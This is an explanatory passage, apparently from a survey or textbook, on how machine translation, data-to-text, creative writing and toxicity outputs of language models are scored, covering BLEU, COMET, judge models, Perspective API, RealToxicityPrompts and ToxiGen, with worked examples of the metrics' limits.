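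Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets, where errors in scoring single sentences partly cancel out. It still often matches people's judgements poorly. *LQM* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.289 between a variant of BLEU and human scores that weighted errors by severity. The researchers attribute the gap to errors such as the wrong dialect or form of address, which counting shared words doesn't capture well. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU matched people's preferences little better than chance for translations from Spanish into Esperanto, though it did better from Esperanto into Spanish.

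The main replacements are neural networks that learn from human ratings of earlier translations. Two of them, MetricX and COMET, matched human judgements best in the Esperanto test, although neither was trained on ratings of Esperanto translations. But training on ratings doesn't guarantee that a metric will match human judgements well. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested automatic metrics on 60 translations of Galen, an ancient Greek medical writer. COMET's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with expert MQM scores, while the correlation for BLEURT, another metric trained on human judgements, was only 0.32. Small differences between metrics mean little with so few translations.

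### What WMT found

Each year, WMT's organisers test how well automatic metrics match human raters. In 2025 they compared 48 scoring systems and variants across 16 language pairs. Raters used MQM for two pairs and a simpler method, error span annotation (ESA), for the other 14. ESA raters mark each error and its severity but not its category, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100, with 33 described as "flawed" and 66 as "good".

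Lavie and colleagues report that judges built on large language models did best at identifying which of two translation systems was better overall, but did worse at comparing individual translations of the same passage. In the second task, the top three groups in the ranking included YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference and haven't been trained on ratings. One of them, chrF, just counts shared runs of characters. The result surprised the organisers because trained metrics had done better in recent years, and they say it needs further analysis. They had chosen unusually difficult passages, which may have hurt metrics trained on easier text.

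WMT's challenge sets, collections of examples designed to expose faults, showed that some automatic metrics, too, overrate fluent text that has nothing to do with the original. The metrics were also much worse than people at locating errors precisely and judging their severity.

Translation systems can also exploit a metric. Some generate several candidate translations and use an automatic score to choose one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour such systems, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

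Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme for the 2026 conference, lists that year's findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *CompactQE*, where their open models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, matched human comparisons of whole systems better than traditional neural metrics did. Scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because in 2026 raters used a new version of ESA in which they assess several translations at once. Professionals translated the 2025 references from scratch, whereas WMT (2026) announced that any references for 2026 would be machine translations that people had edited or that had been selected and reviewed automatically. This change could affect metrics such as chrF, which rely entirely on the reference.

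### From a score back to a verdict

A publisher with thousands of translated passages needs to know which ones a person should check, so it has to turn each graded score into a yes or a no. In one of WMT's 2026 tasks, systems separate passages that contain errors from those that don't, and are scored with MCC, the coefficient also used for CoLA.

The result depends on the cutoff. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe a system in which GPT-5.4 scores each passage without looking for specific errors or explaining its score. In most of their development data, a passage counted as error-free if human raters gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. But the new version of ESA might change that criterion, so they looked for prompts whose MCC stayed high over a broad range of cutoffs, even if another prompt had a higher maximum. This approach is sensible for anyone who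 can't test a cutoff on data like their own.

A score alone is less useful for fixing a translation, because it doesn't show whether the meaning or the style is wrong. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an assessment of accuracy, fluency and completeness before giving a score. In one example, the English original argues for buying things made by people who earn a living wage. The German translation loses this idea and contains a phrase that makes no sense, and the model's assessment identifies both errors.

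During training, the model earns a reward only if its scores put two translations in the same order as human raters did, and a larger one if the scores are also close to theirs. The training doesn't directly reward a correct assessment, so the model could rank translations correctly for the wrong reasons. Tan and colleagues addressed this by having a system revise translations using the assessments. The revisions improved the output of several models, which suggests that the assessments contain useful criticism, though not that every criticism is right.

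### Writing from data that a model may disbelieve

A model that turns a table or database into prose can also write fluently while misstating the data. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested whether models make more mistakes when the data contradict what they learned in training. They took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, written as triples such as "Battle of White Mountain | year | 1620", and made false versions by swapping in other real names, places and dates, and fictional versions by inserting invented ones. Nine open models then wrote sentences from the data in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers.

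A judge model scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and again for fluency. For faithfulness, it received the triples and instructions never to penalise a claim for being implausible. For fluency, it didn't receive the triples, so it couldn't mark a sentence down for departing from them. It received only a list of their names and terms, so that it wouldn't mistake an unfamiliar Czech name for an error. Its instructions give the example of a Czech sentence meaning "Prague is the highest mountain in Slovakia", which must score 5 for fluency.

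The models were almost as faithful to false data as to true data. The table shows how much lower two judges scored them on false data, and how well each judge's faithfulness scores agreed with human scores on a sample not used to tune the instructions.

| Judge | Faithfulness | Fluency | Agreement with people (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −0.049 | −0.071 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | −0.177 | −0.198 | 0.350 |

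Both judges scored the same texts, so the difference between the rows comes from the judges. An evaluator who had used only DeepSeek would have reported an effect more than three times as large as Kimi's. Even Kimi's small figure may partly reflect bias. On the texts that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points when the data were true and by 0.16 when they were false. The gap between those two figures, 0.19 points, is about four times the effect found with Kimi. We can't correct the effect by subtracting this gap, because the researchers chose a sample with an unusually large share of poor texts.

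Implausible data did cause some errors. Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the real date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he hadn't been born by then. But such cases were too rare to affect the averages much, and telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference overall.

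The language had a much larger effect. In Upper Sorbian, the two largest models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness but only 3.53 for fluency, so they usually got the facts right in awkward sentences. A single combined score would have hidden this. The three smallest models averaged 1.43 for faithfulness, but they didn't necessarily get nearly all the facts wrong. The judge's instructions give the lowest faithfulness score to any text that is in the wrong language or merely copies the triples, and small models often produced such texts. Hiding the triples kept factual mistakes out of the fluency score, but language failures still lowered the faithfulness score. The fluency scores for Upper Sorbian are uncertain, because none of the people who checked the judges spoke the language.

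## Creative writing: scoring without a right answer

"Prague is the highest mountain in Slovakia" would be a mistake in a travel guide, but it could open a good story. Fiction has no source to match and isn't meant to be factual, so evaluators need other standards. Suppose a chatbot writes a story about a town library that lends out dreams.

- **Consistency.** If the library burns down on page one, nobody can borrow a dream from it on page four unless the story accounts for this.
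- **Purpose.** The characters and events should contribute something. A librarian who appears for half a paragraph and vanishes probably doesn't.
- **Originality.** The story should give readers something they haven't met many times before.

Consistency is the closest of these to groundedness, because the earlier pages act as the source for the later ones. An evaluator could split the story into claims and look for contradictions. But a contradiction may be deliberate, as when a narrator lies. Consistency is also easy to achieve, for example by writing a story in which a man waits for the library to open and it does.

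### Novelty and value

Most definitions of creativity require both novelty and value. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) cites two standard versions. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger require originality and effectiveness, while Margaret Boden requires that an idea be new, surprising and valuable. Requiring both novelty and value rules out random strings of words as well as copies of famous stories.

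A single score hides which of the two is missing. Here are three invented stories, rated from 1 to 5:

| Story | Novelty | Value | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar tale, well told | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| A strange idea, badly muddled | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| A fairly fresh idea, fairly well told | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

All three stories have the same average rating. Multiplying the ratings gives the third story the highest score but still leaves the first two tied, although an editor might reject the first and ask for a rewrite of the second.

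More novel writing can also be less valuable. Tutone and colleagues found that readers rated stories with less predictable wording (higher perplexity) as slightly less effective, with a correlation of −0.23.

### *Art or Artifice?*

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) replaced the single score with 14 yes-or-no tests. Eight experts, including novelists and teachers of creative writing, proposed 126 measures, which the researchers sorted into 14 groups. One test combines novelty and value by checking whether the story has turns that are "both surprising and appropriate". Others check whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés.

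The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-4 summarise each plot in one sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then wrote stories of similar length from the summaries. Ten other experts applied the tests without being told who had written what, with three reading each story. The table shows how often the stories passed. The two middle columns are averages of the results for individual tests.

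| Writer | Five tests of craft, such as pacing and endings | Three tests of originality | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 38.3% | 24.0% | 27.9% |
| Claude 1.3 | 44.4% | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| *New Yorker* authors | 91.7% | 76.9% | 84.7% |

GPT-4 and Claude had almost the same total score, but GPT-4 passed the originality tests more than twice as often as Claude, while Claude did better on craft. Craft counts for more in the total because it has five tests and originality has three.

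The experts' agreement on individual tests was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.41. Their total scores for each story had a correlation of 0.69, probably partly because the set mixed acclaimed and weak stories. Agreement was only 0.27 on coherence, which sounds like one of the more objective tests, but 0.66 on whether a story had a meaning beneath its surface.

The researchers also had the three models apply the tests. The models agreed with the experts' majority verdict about as often as chance would produce, with an average kappa between −0.01 and 0.04.

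These results describe models from 2023, and the comparison favoured the human authors. *The New Yorker*'s editors had already selected the 12 stories for publication, while the models worked from a one-sentence summary and had to keep expanding their drafts to reach the required length. Chakrabarty and colleagues also warn that their experts came from Western literary fiction, so the tests reflect that tradition's taste. A work in the tradition of the playwright Bertolt Brecht might fail the test on endings because it deliberately denies its audience a satisfying one.

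### Judge models as critics

Later studies tested newer judges. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 150 plots written by people, labelled creative, and 150 written by language models, labelled uncreative. A judge model rated each plot from 1 to 5 on several qualities. To require value as well as novelty, the researchers kept only plots that scored at least 4 for both logic and originality.

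Only three of the 300 plots passed, all written by people. The filter therefore missed 147 of the 150 "creative" plots and correctly rejected the other 150, for an accuracy of 51%. Lu and colleagues conclude that such judges do little better than guessing.

Much of this failure comes from the cutoff of 4, which removed almost every plot because the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely gave high marks. Before filtering, the judge could tell the human plots from the model plots fairly well. It gave the human plots an average of 2.69 and the model plots 2.02, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen model plot about 76% of the time.

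The labels are also doubtful, because they record who wrote a plot, not how creative it is. When people picked the more creative text from 30 random pairs in each of the study's datasets, their choices matched the labels 73% of the time, so a judge that agreed perfectly with those people would disagree with many of the labels. The judge models were also unstable, which is a more serious problem. When the researchers ran the same evaluation three times, the results were consistent in only 40% of cases.

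Tutone and colleagues avoided the problem with labels by asking readers. They took 100 stories that people had written for WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write from a suggested premise. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote another 100 from other premises on the forum. In total, 115 readers gave 441 sets of ratings, each covering 11 qualities on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same qualities one at a time so that one rating wouldn't affect the next. Neither the readers nor the judge was told who had written each story. The table shows four of the 11 averages.

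| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration (detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers saw little difference between the two groups, except that they found the AI stories more detailed and more authentic. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. On six of them, it gave every AI story full marks, so those scores can't distinguish one AI story from another. The judge's bias is better described as a preference for machine-written prose than as a self-preference, the term Tutone and colleagues use, because Llama wrote none of the stories.

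On the human stories, the judge's ranking agreed only weakly with the readers'. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. This may be partly because each story had only about 2.2 readers. If one reader's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, an average over 2.2 readers has a reliability of about 0.35, and even a judge that scored every story at its true average would have a tau of only about 0.4 with the readers' scores. Against that limit, 0.31 is respectable. But the result for surprise is still close to zero, and the small number of readers can't explain why the judge preferred AI stories.

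The study has other limits. Its only judge was an older open model, and a newer one might do better. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian. Many readers may therefore have compared machine-written stories with machine translations of human ones, which could have hidden differences in style.

### When judges and readers agree

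*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. The researchers used Reddit votes to make 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, each pair answering the same prompt. The more popular story in a pair had to have been posted later, because older posts have more time to collect votes. The researchers also balanced the pairs for length, since the longer story had been winning 65% of the time.

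Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more popular story in 73% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Small open models scored 56–60%. Reward models that the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Having a reward model write out its reasoning first reduced its accuracy to 72%, although the same step often helps in mathematics.

These results are consistent with the study by Tutone and colleagues because the task here was easier. People wrote both stories in each pair, so a preference for machine prose couldn't interfere. The votes also combined many readers' opinions, and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal votes.

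Agreement was weaker on new stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time, a small gap between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

How closely a judge model agrees with people also depends on which quality it scores. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven judge models with five people on 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. For human-written texts, the average correlation between the models' scores and the people's was 0.40 for originality, 0.34 for creativity, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Giving the judges scored examples or combining several judges did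 not reliably help.

### Expert and lay readers

All these comparisons treat readers' opinions as one thing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of expert and general readers. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three AI models received the same task, with instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete published work. The 28 writers, serving as the expert readers, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better-written passage from pairs of one human and one AI text. No expert judged their own work.

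Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than percentages do. They estimate that experts chose the fine-tuned model's passage 58% of the time and give the odds ratio as 1.87. These figures fit the formula $(p/(1-p))^2$, where $p$ is the chance that a reader chooses the AI text. The table uses the same formula to convert the results for models given only instructions and examples.

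| Readers | Chose AI with instructions and examples | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | about 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

When the AI was given only instructions and examples, the two groups had opposite preferences. After fine-tuning, both preferred the AI. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages produced with instructions and examples alone but only 3% of those produced after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had removed most of the signs it detects. Clichés were one of these signs, but stylistic features such as clichés explained only about 16% of the link between detectable AI text and the experts' dislike of it.

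This is strong evidence that a model can write a short passage that experts like, and it suggests that the pass rates in *Art or Artifice?* are out of date. It is weaker evidence of creativity, because the prompts specified the content in detail and everyone had to imitate someone else's style, so the comparison mostly tested value. The human writers might also have done better in their own voices.

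*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, examines the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences served the whole. The two groups were applying different standards, so a model's clear, orderly prose can satisfy general readers without satisfying experts.

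When 21 of the writers later learned from the researchers that they had preferred AI passages, many lost confidence in their own judgement. Some began to value writing for the writer's process and intention, which a score of the text alone cannot measure, rather than for the quality of the text.

### Sameness across many outputs

Every method so far scores stories one at a time or in pairs, so none can detect that a system keeps writing the same story. Suppose one system answers 100 requests for a story about a library with the same excellent story, which scores 5 each time. Another writes 100 different stories that average 4. The first system has the higher average, but a magazine could use only one story from it.

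To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the outputs with each other. One simple measure is the average difference between all pairs of $n$ stories:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\text{sim}(i,j)\bigr).$$

Here $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is a program's estimate of how similar stories $i$ and $j$ are, with 1 for identical stories. The first system gets $D=0$. Tutone and colleagues apply this formula to the sentences within one story, so their score measures how varied that story is but not whether the system's next story will be the same. A system that writes a different kind of nonsense each time would have a high $D$, so an evaluator still needs a score for quality.

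Lu and colleagues measured sameness in sentence structure by looking for common sequences of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by a noun and a verb. At least one common sequence appeared in 96.7% of the model-written plots, compared with 77.3% of the human ones. The models often introduced a twist by writing that someone's "life takes a turn when she meets" somebody. A reader would notice this repetition only after reading many plots.

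The percentages depend on the method, which counts only the 100 most common sequences of a given length. They also concern sentences, so they don't show that the plots were alike. Experts in *Art or Artifice?* noticed a similar repetition of wording because each read several stories. One noted that "inky sky" kept appearing.

### When readers disagree

In the study of expert and general readers, agreement about quality was low. For passages by models given only instructions and examples, kappa was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. A kappa of 0.08 would suggest careless raters in a test with right answers, but for fiction it could also mean that readers have different tastes.

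Agreement between readers can't show whether they have firm but different preferences or no firm preference at all. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B. It might be that 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that every reader picks A with a probability of 0.6. In both cases, two randomly chosen readers would agree 52% of the time, so kappa would be the same. An evaluator can tell the cases apart by asking the same readers again after they have forgotten their answers. In the first case, everyone would repeat their choice, while in the second only about 52% would.

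Raters sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong about the text, as when a reader misses the fire on page one and calls the dream library's story consistent. But random error can't explain why experts preferred the human passages while general readers preferred the AI ones. It would have pulled both groups' preferences towards 50%, and they fell clearly on opposite sides of it. Averaging the two groups would produce a score that describes neither. Some disagreements also follow raters' identities, which matters even more when they judge whether a text is offensive.

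The experts' higher agreement doesn't make them right, because people with similar training tend to learn similar standards. Evaluators can also create agreement by having annotators practise together. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) held meetings for two annotators to practise scoring, and their intraclass correlation for originality was then about 0.7. Two people can therefore apply one rubric similarly, but other Persian readers might still disagree with their scores.

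An evaluator therefore has to decide whose judgement a score should predict. Fein and colleagues acknowledge reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A judge trained on their votes may predict their taste well, but a publisher of children's books would need ratings from children.

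## Toxicity: what a score between 0 and 1 measures

Readers disagree about what is offensive, as they do about literary quality, but for most of the past decade many researchers measured offensiveness with a single number from a program called Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google company, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and researchers could use it for free. They sent it a text and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

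*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and another 29 used it to filter their training text.

### A probability, not an amount

The score estimates the chance that a reader would call the text toxic. A score of 0.9 means that about nine in ten readers would, and 0.45 means that slightly fewer than half would, but the first text isn't necessarily twice as offensive. Nearly everyone would agree that "The librarian is an idiot" is rude, though it does little harm. A veiled threat against the librarian is much worse but might score lower, because some readers would miss it. Google's technical description of the service also explains the score as a level of confidence in the label.

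Some researchers treat the score as a calibrated probability, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. In such a set, a comment with a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely to be toxic as harmless. If only 5% of the comments on a library's website are toxic, there are 19 harmless comments for each toxic one. The odds that a comment with the same score is toxic are then 9 to 19, or a 32% chance.

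Jigsaw's definition of toxicity also has problems. The published version requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions to raters accepted either. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxic posts may keep some readers in a discussion rather than drive them away.

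### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to test how often language models write toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and gave the first half to a model as a prompt. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scored them.

Expected maximum toxicity is the average, across prompts, of the highest score among a prompt's continuations. If $t(c_{p,i})$ is the score of continuation $i$ of prompt $p$, and there are $n$ prompts with $k$ continuations each, it is

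$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\max_{1\leq i\leq k} t(c_{p,i}).$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Here are invented scores for two prompts:

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest of first two | Highest of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The librarian told him to" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "The queue at the desk was" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

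With two continuations per prompt, expected maximum toxicity is $(0.20+0.30)/2=0.25$ and toxicity probability is 0. With four, the same model gets 0.45 and 0.5. Adding continuations can raise either measure but never lower it. If each continuation has a 3% chance of a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher, the chance that at least one of $k$ does so is $1-0.97^k$, which is 14% for 5 continuations, 53% for 25 and 95% for 100.

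When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity also rose with the number of texts, from 0.44 for 25 texts to 0.65 for 100. Its toxicity probability for 25 texts was 0.33, which implies that only about 1.6% of individual texts reached 0.5.

Results are therefore comparable only if evaluators sample the same number of continuations per prompt, but the Stanford benchmark HELM uses five, while *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, uses ten. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* also reports the average score of all continuations, which doesn't tend to rise as the sample grows.

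With non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 0.50. That was alarming in 2020, but the figure is now out of date because GPT-3 was then a plain text predictor, without the later training that chatbots receive. The toxicity of the worst of many outputs is still worth measuring, because a public chatbot writes millions of them. Both this measure and toxicity probability assess only the text, so they don't show whether a model that writes harmless text has harmless aims.

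### What the filters removed

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways to lower these numbers: removing web pages with high Perspective scores from a model's training text, using another classifier to reject toxic outputs, and steering the model away from toxic wording as it wrote. Together, they cut toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

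Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. But after the strongest filtering, they judged that most of the continuations Perspective still scored above 0.75 were harmless. Some of this is to be expected. Suppose Perspective flags 50 outputs, of which 40 are toxic and 10 are harmless. If a filter removes 38 of the toxic ones and none of the harmless ones, 10 of the 12 that remain are false alarms. Lowering the score further would then mostly suppress harmless text.

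Many of the false alarms mentioned minorities. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, with 78% of the pages removed, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The model became worse at predicting all kinds of text, but it worsened more on sentences about actresses than about male actors, and more on sentences about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans. It also worsened more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in a variety closer to white Americans' usage. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same difference between dialects. A model can get a better toxicity score partly by losing the ability to write about some people, or to write the way they do.

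The score can also exaggerate differences between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after tweets in African American English and 0.14 after tweets in the other variety. Human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both, but they rated only 100 continuations for each, too few to rule out a small difference.

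### A measure that changed and is now closing

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran the unchanged *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts through Perspective again in February 2023. The number that counted as toxic had fallen by nearly half since 2020, from 21,744 to 11,676.

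Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored saved outputs from the 37 models then in HELM. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, even though its outputs were the same. Rescoring usually lowered old results, so comparing a new method's score with an older method's published score would have made the new method look better than it was. They therefore advise researchers to rescore all the texts in a comparison at the same time.

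That remedy will soon be unavailable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers users no help in moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but that record can't provide scores for new texts.

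No single tool has replaced it, and each candidate has a weakness:

- **Detoxify** is an open classifier whose developers trained it on comments that Jigsaw had released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did.
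- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma**, open models from Meta and Google, judge a text against a written policy. Evaluators can choose their own definition, but results then depend on the policy's wording, so they need to publish it along with the model's version.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that none of these tools both gives repeatable results and makes clear what it measures.

### Three hard cases

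A newspaper report that quotes a slur a man shouted at a librarian contains the same word as the abuse, but it describes an insult without making one. The report should score far lower than the shout, though perhaps not zero, because some readers object to seeing the word anywhere. A classifier that relies on individual words will tend to score both highly. Google's technical description includes an optional field for the article or comment that a text responds to, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the service scores each text in isolation. They cite research in which the service labelled counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose abuse, as hateful.

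A reclaimed word is an old insult that members of the insulted group now use for themselves. "The queer book club meets on Tuesdays" is harmless if the club chose the name, but Perspective flagged reclaimed words too often. Whether such a word should count as toxic may also depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no group identity and so can't safely use reclaimed slurs as a member of the group can. They accept that this won't hold for every application, and a novelist who asks for realistic dialogue is a plausible exception. A program that receives only the text can't take into account who wrote it or for what purpose.

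Polite text can be toxic and still get a low score. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. Over 98% contain no slurs or swear words. One toxic example is the claim that breeding has made a group good at sport and entertainment but not much else, and a harmless example is that child abuse, racism and sexism are wrong. The paper gives examples of classifiers, including Perspective, mistaking toxic statements for neutral ones and harmless statements for hateful ones.

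For about 14,000 of the statements, the researchers deliberately made a classifier more likely to err. As GPT-3 wrote each statement, a program combined the model's probability for each possible next word with the classifier's toxicity score for the sentence so far. The program favoured words that lowered the score when the statement was meant to be toxic, and words that raised it when the statement was meant to be harmless. These statements are useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses, but they can't show how often it fails on ordinary text.

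### Whose judgement the score predicts

If a toxicity score is the chance that a reader would object, it depends on who the readers are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the posts that expressed prejudice against Black people less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did more conservative participants (−0.37). Ratings of these posts differed less by race, averaging 3.85 out of 5 among Black participants and 3.59 among white participants, so beliefs explained more than race did. Conservative participants and those with higher racism scores were, however, more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as toxic.

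Fifteen posts is a small sample. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. The links between raters' beliefs and their ratings of the prejudiced posts were in the same direction as in the first study, but fewer were statistically significant.

Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racism scale. A low score for such a post might therefore reflect what those readers would tolerate rather than what most readers would. Nobody outside Jigsaw can tell whether its raters caused this, because Jigsaw never documented who they were.

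### Severity, and the spread of opinion

An evaluator can instead ask a judge model to rate how harmful a text is. The model can use the scale Hartvigsen and colleagues gave human raters, from 1 (clearly harmless) to 5 (very offensive or abusive). The table shows how ten people might rate three comments.

| Comment | Ratings | Share above 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new opening hours are idiotic." | one 1, nine 2s | 90% | 1.9 |
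| A polite claim that a local minority has no use for books | five 1s, five 5s | 50% | 3.0 |
| "The librarian is a lazy fool." | ten 3s | 100% | 3.0 |

If any rating above 1 counts as toxic, an accurate classifier would score the first comment 0.9 and the second 0.5. An accurate severity rating would rank the second comment higher. A website that wants to hide whatever most people find rude needs the classifier score, while one deciding what its moderators should read first needs the severity rating.

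Recent evidence on how well judge models and classifiers agree with people is limited. In the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, judge models' average ratings of *ToxiGen* statements were close to students' averages, but the study used only 25 statements, and they were varied, which makes agreement easier. For Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Gervais and colleagues on tweets from the US Congress, in which no cutoff gave an F1 above 0.33 against human labels. Those labels were for political incivility, which isn't quite what Perspective is meant to measure. They also cite Tonneau and colleagues (2025), who found that Perspective was very poor at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions but still better than academic classifiers. These studies used different texts and measures, so they don't show that judge models are more accurate than classifiers.

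As with other graded scores, averaging severity ratings hides disagreement. The second and third comments in the table, for example, both get 3.0. Disagreement about toxicity is common, and *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments.

Keeping the distribution means publishing how many raters chose each level. Researchers often discard part of it. When Welbl and colleagues averaged their human ratings, they counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as the same, so they lost disagreement about how toxic a text was but kept disagreement about whether it was toxic at all. Even a full distribution doesn't show whether the five people who gave the second comment a 5 belong to the minority it demeans. The evaluator would also have to record who the raters are, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that publishing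 such details puts raters' privacy at risk.

Estimating a distribution also takes more raters than estimating an average. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, two Black raters rated each post, which was enough to find patterns across hundreds of posts but not to estimate how Black readers would see any one of them.

A website still has to decide whether to remove a comment. An average gives every rater the same weight, so a small group's objections barely affect it. If 5 raters in 100 belong to the group that a comment demeans, and they all rate it 5 while the other 95 rate it 1, the average is 1.2. With the distribution of ratings, moderators can set a rule such as reviewing any comment that a fifth of the targeted group rates 5.

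## What scores of text can show about a system's goals

A moderator deciding whether to remove a comment only needs to judge the comment. But a library that plans to let a chatbot order its books needs to know what the chatbot would aim for, because it will make choices that nobody has checked in advance. The library might hope to learn this by scoring what the chatbot writes.

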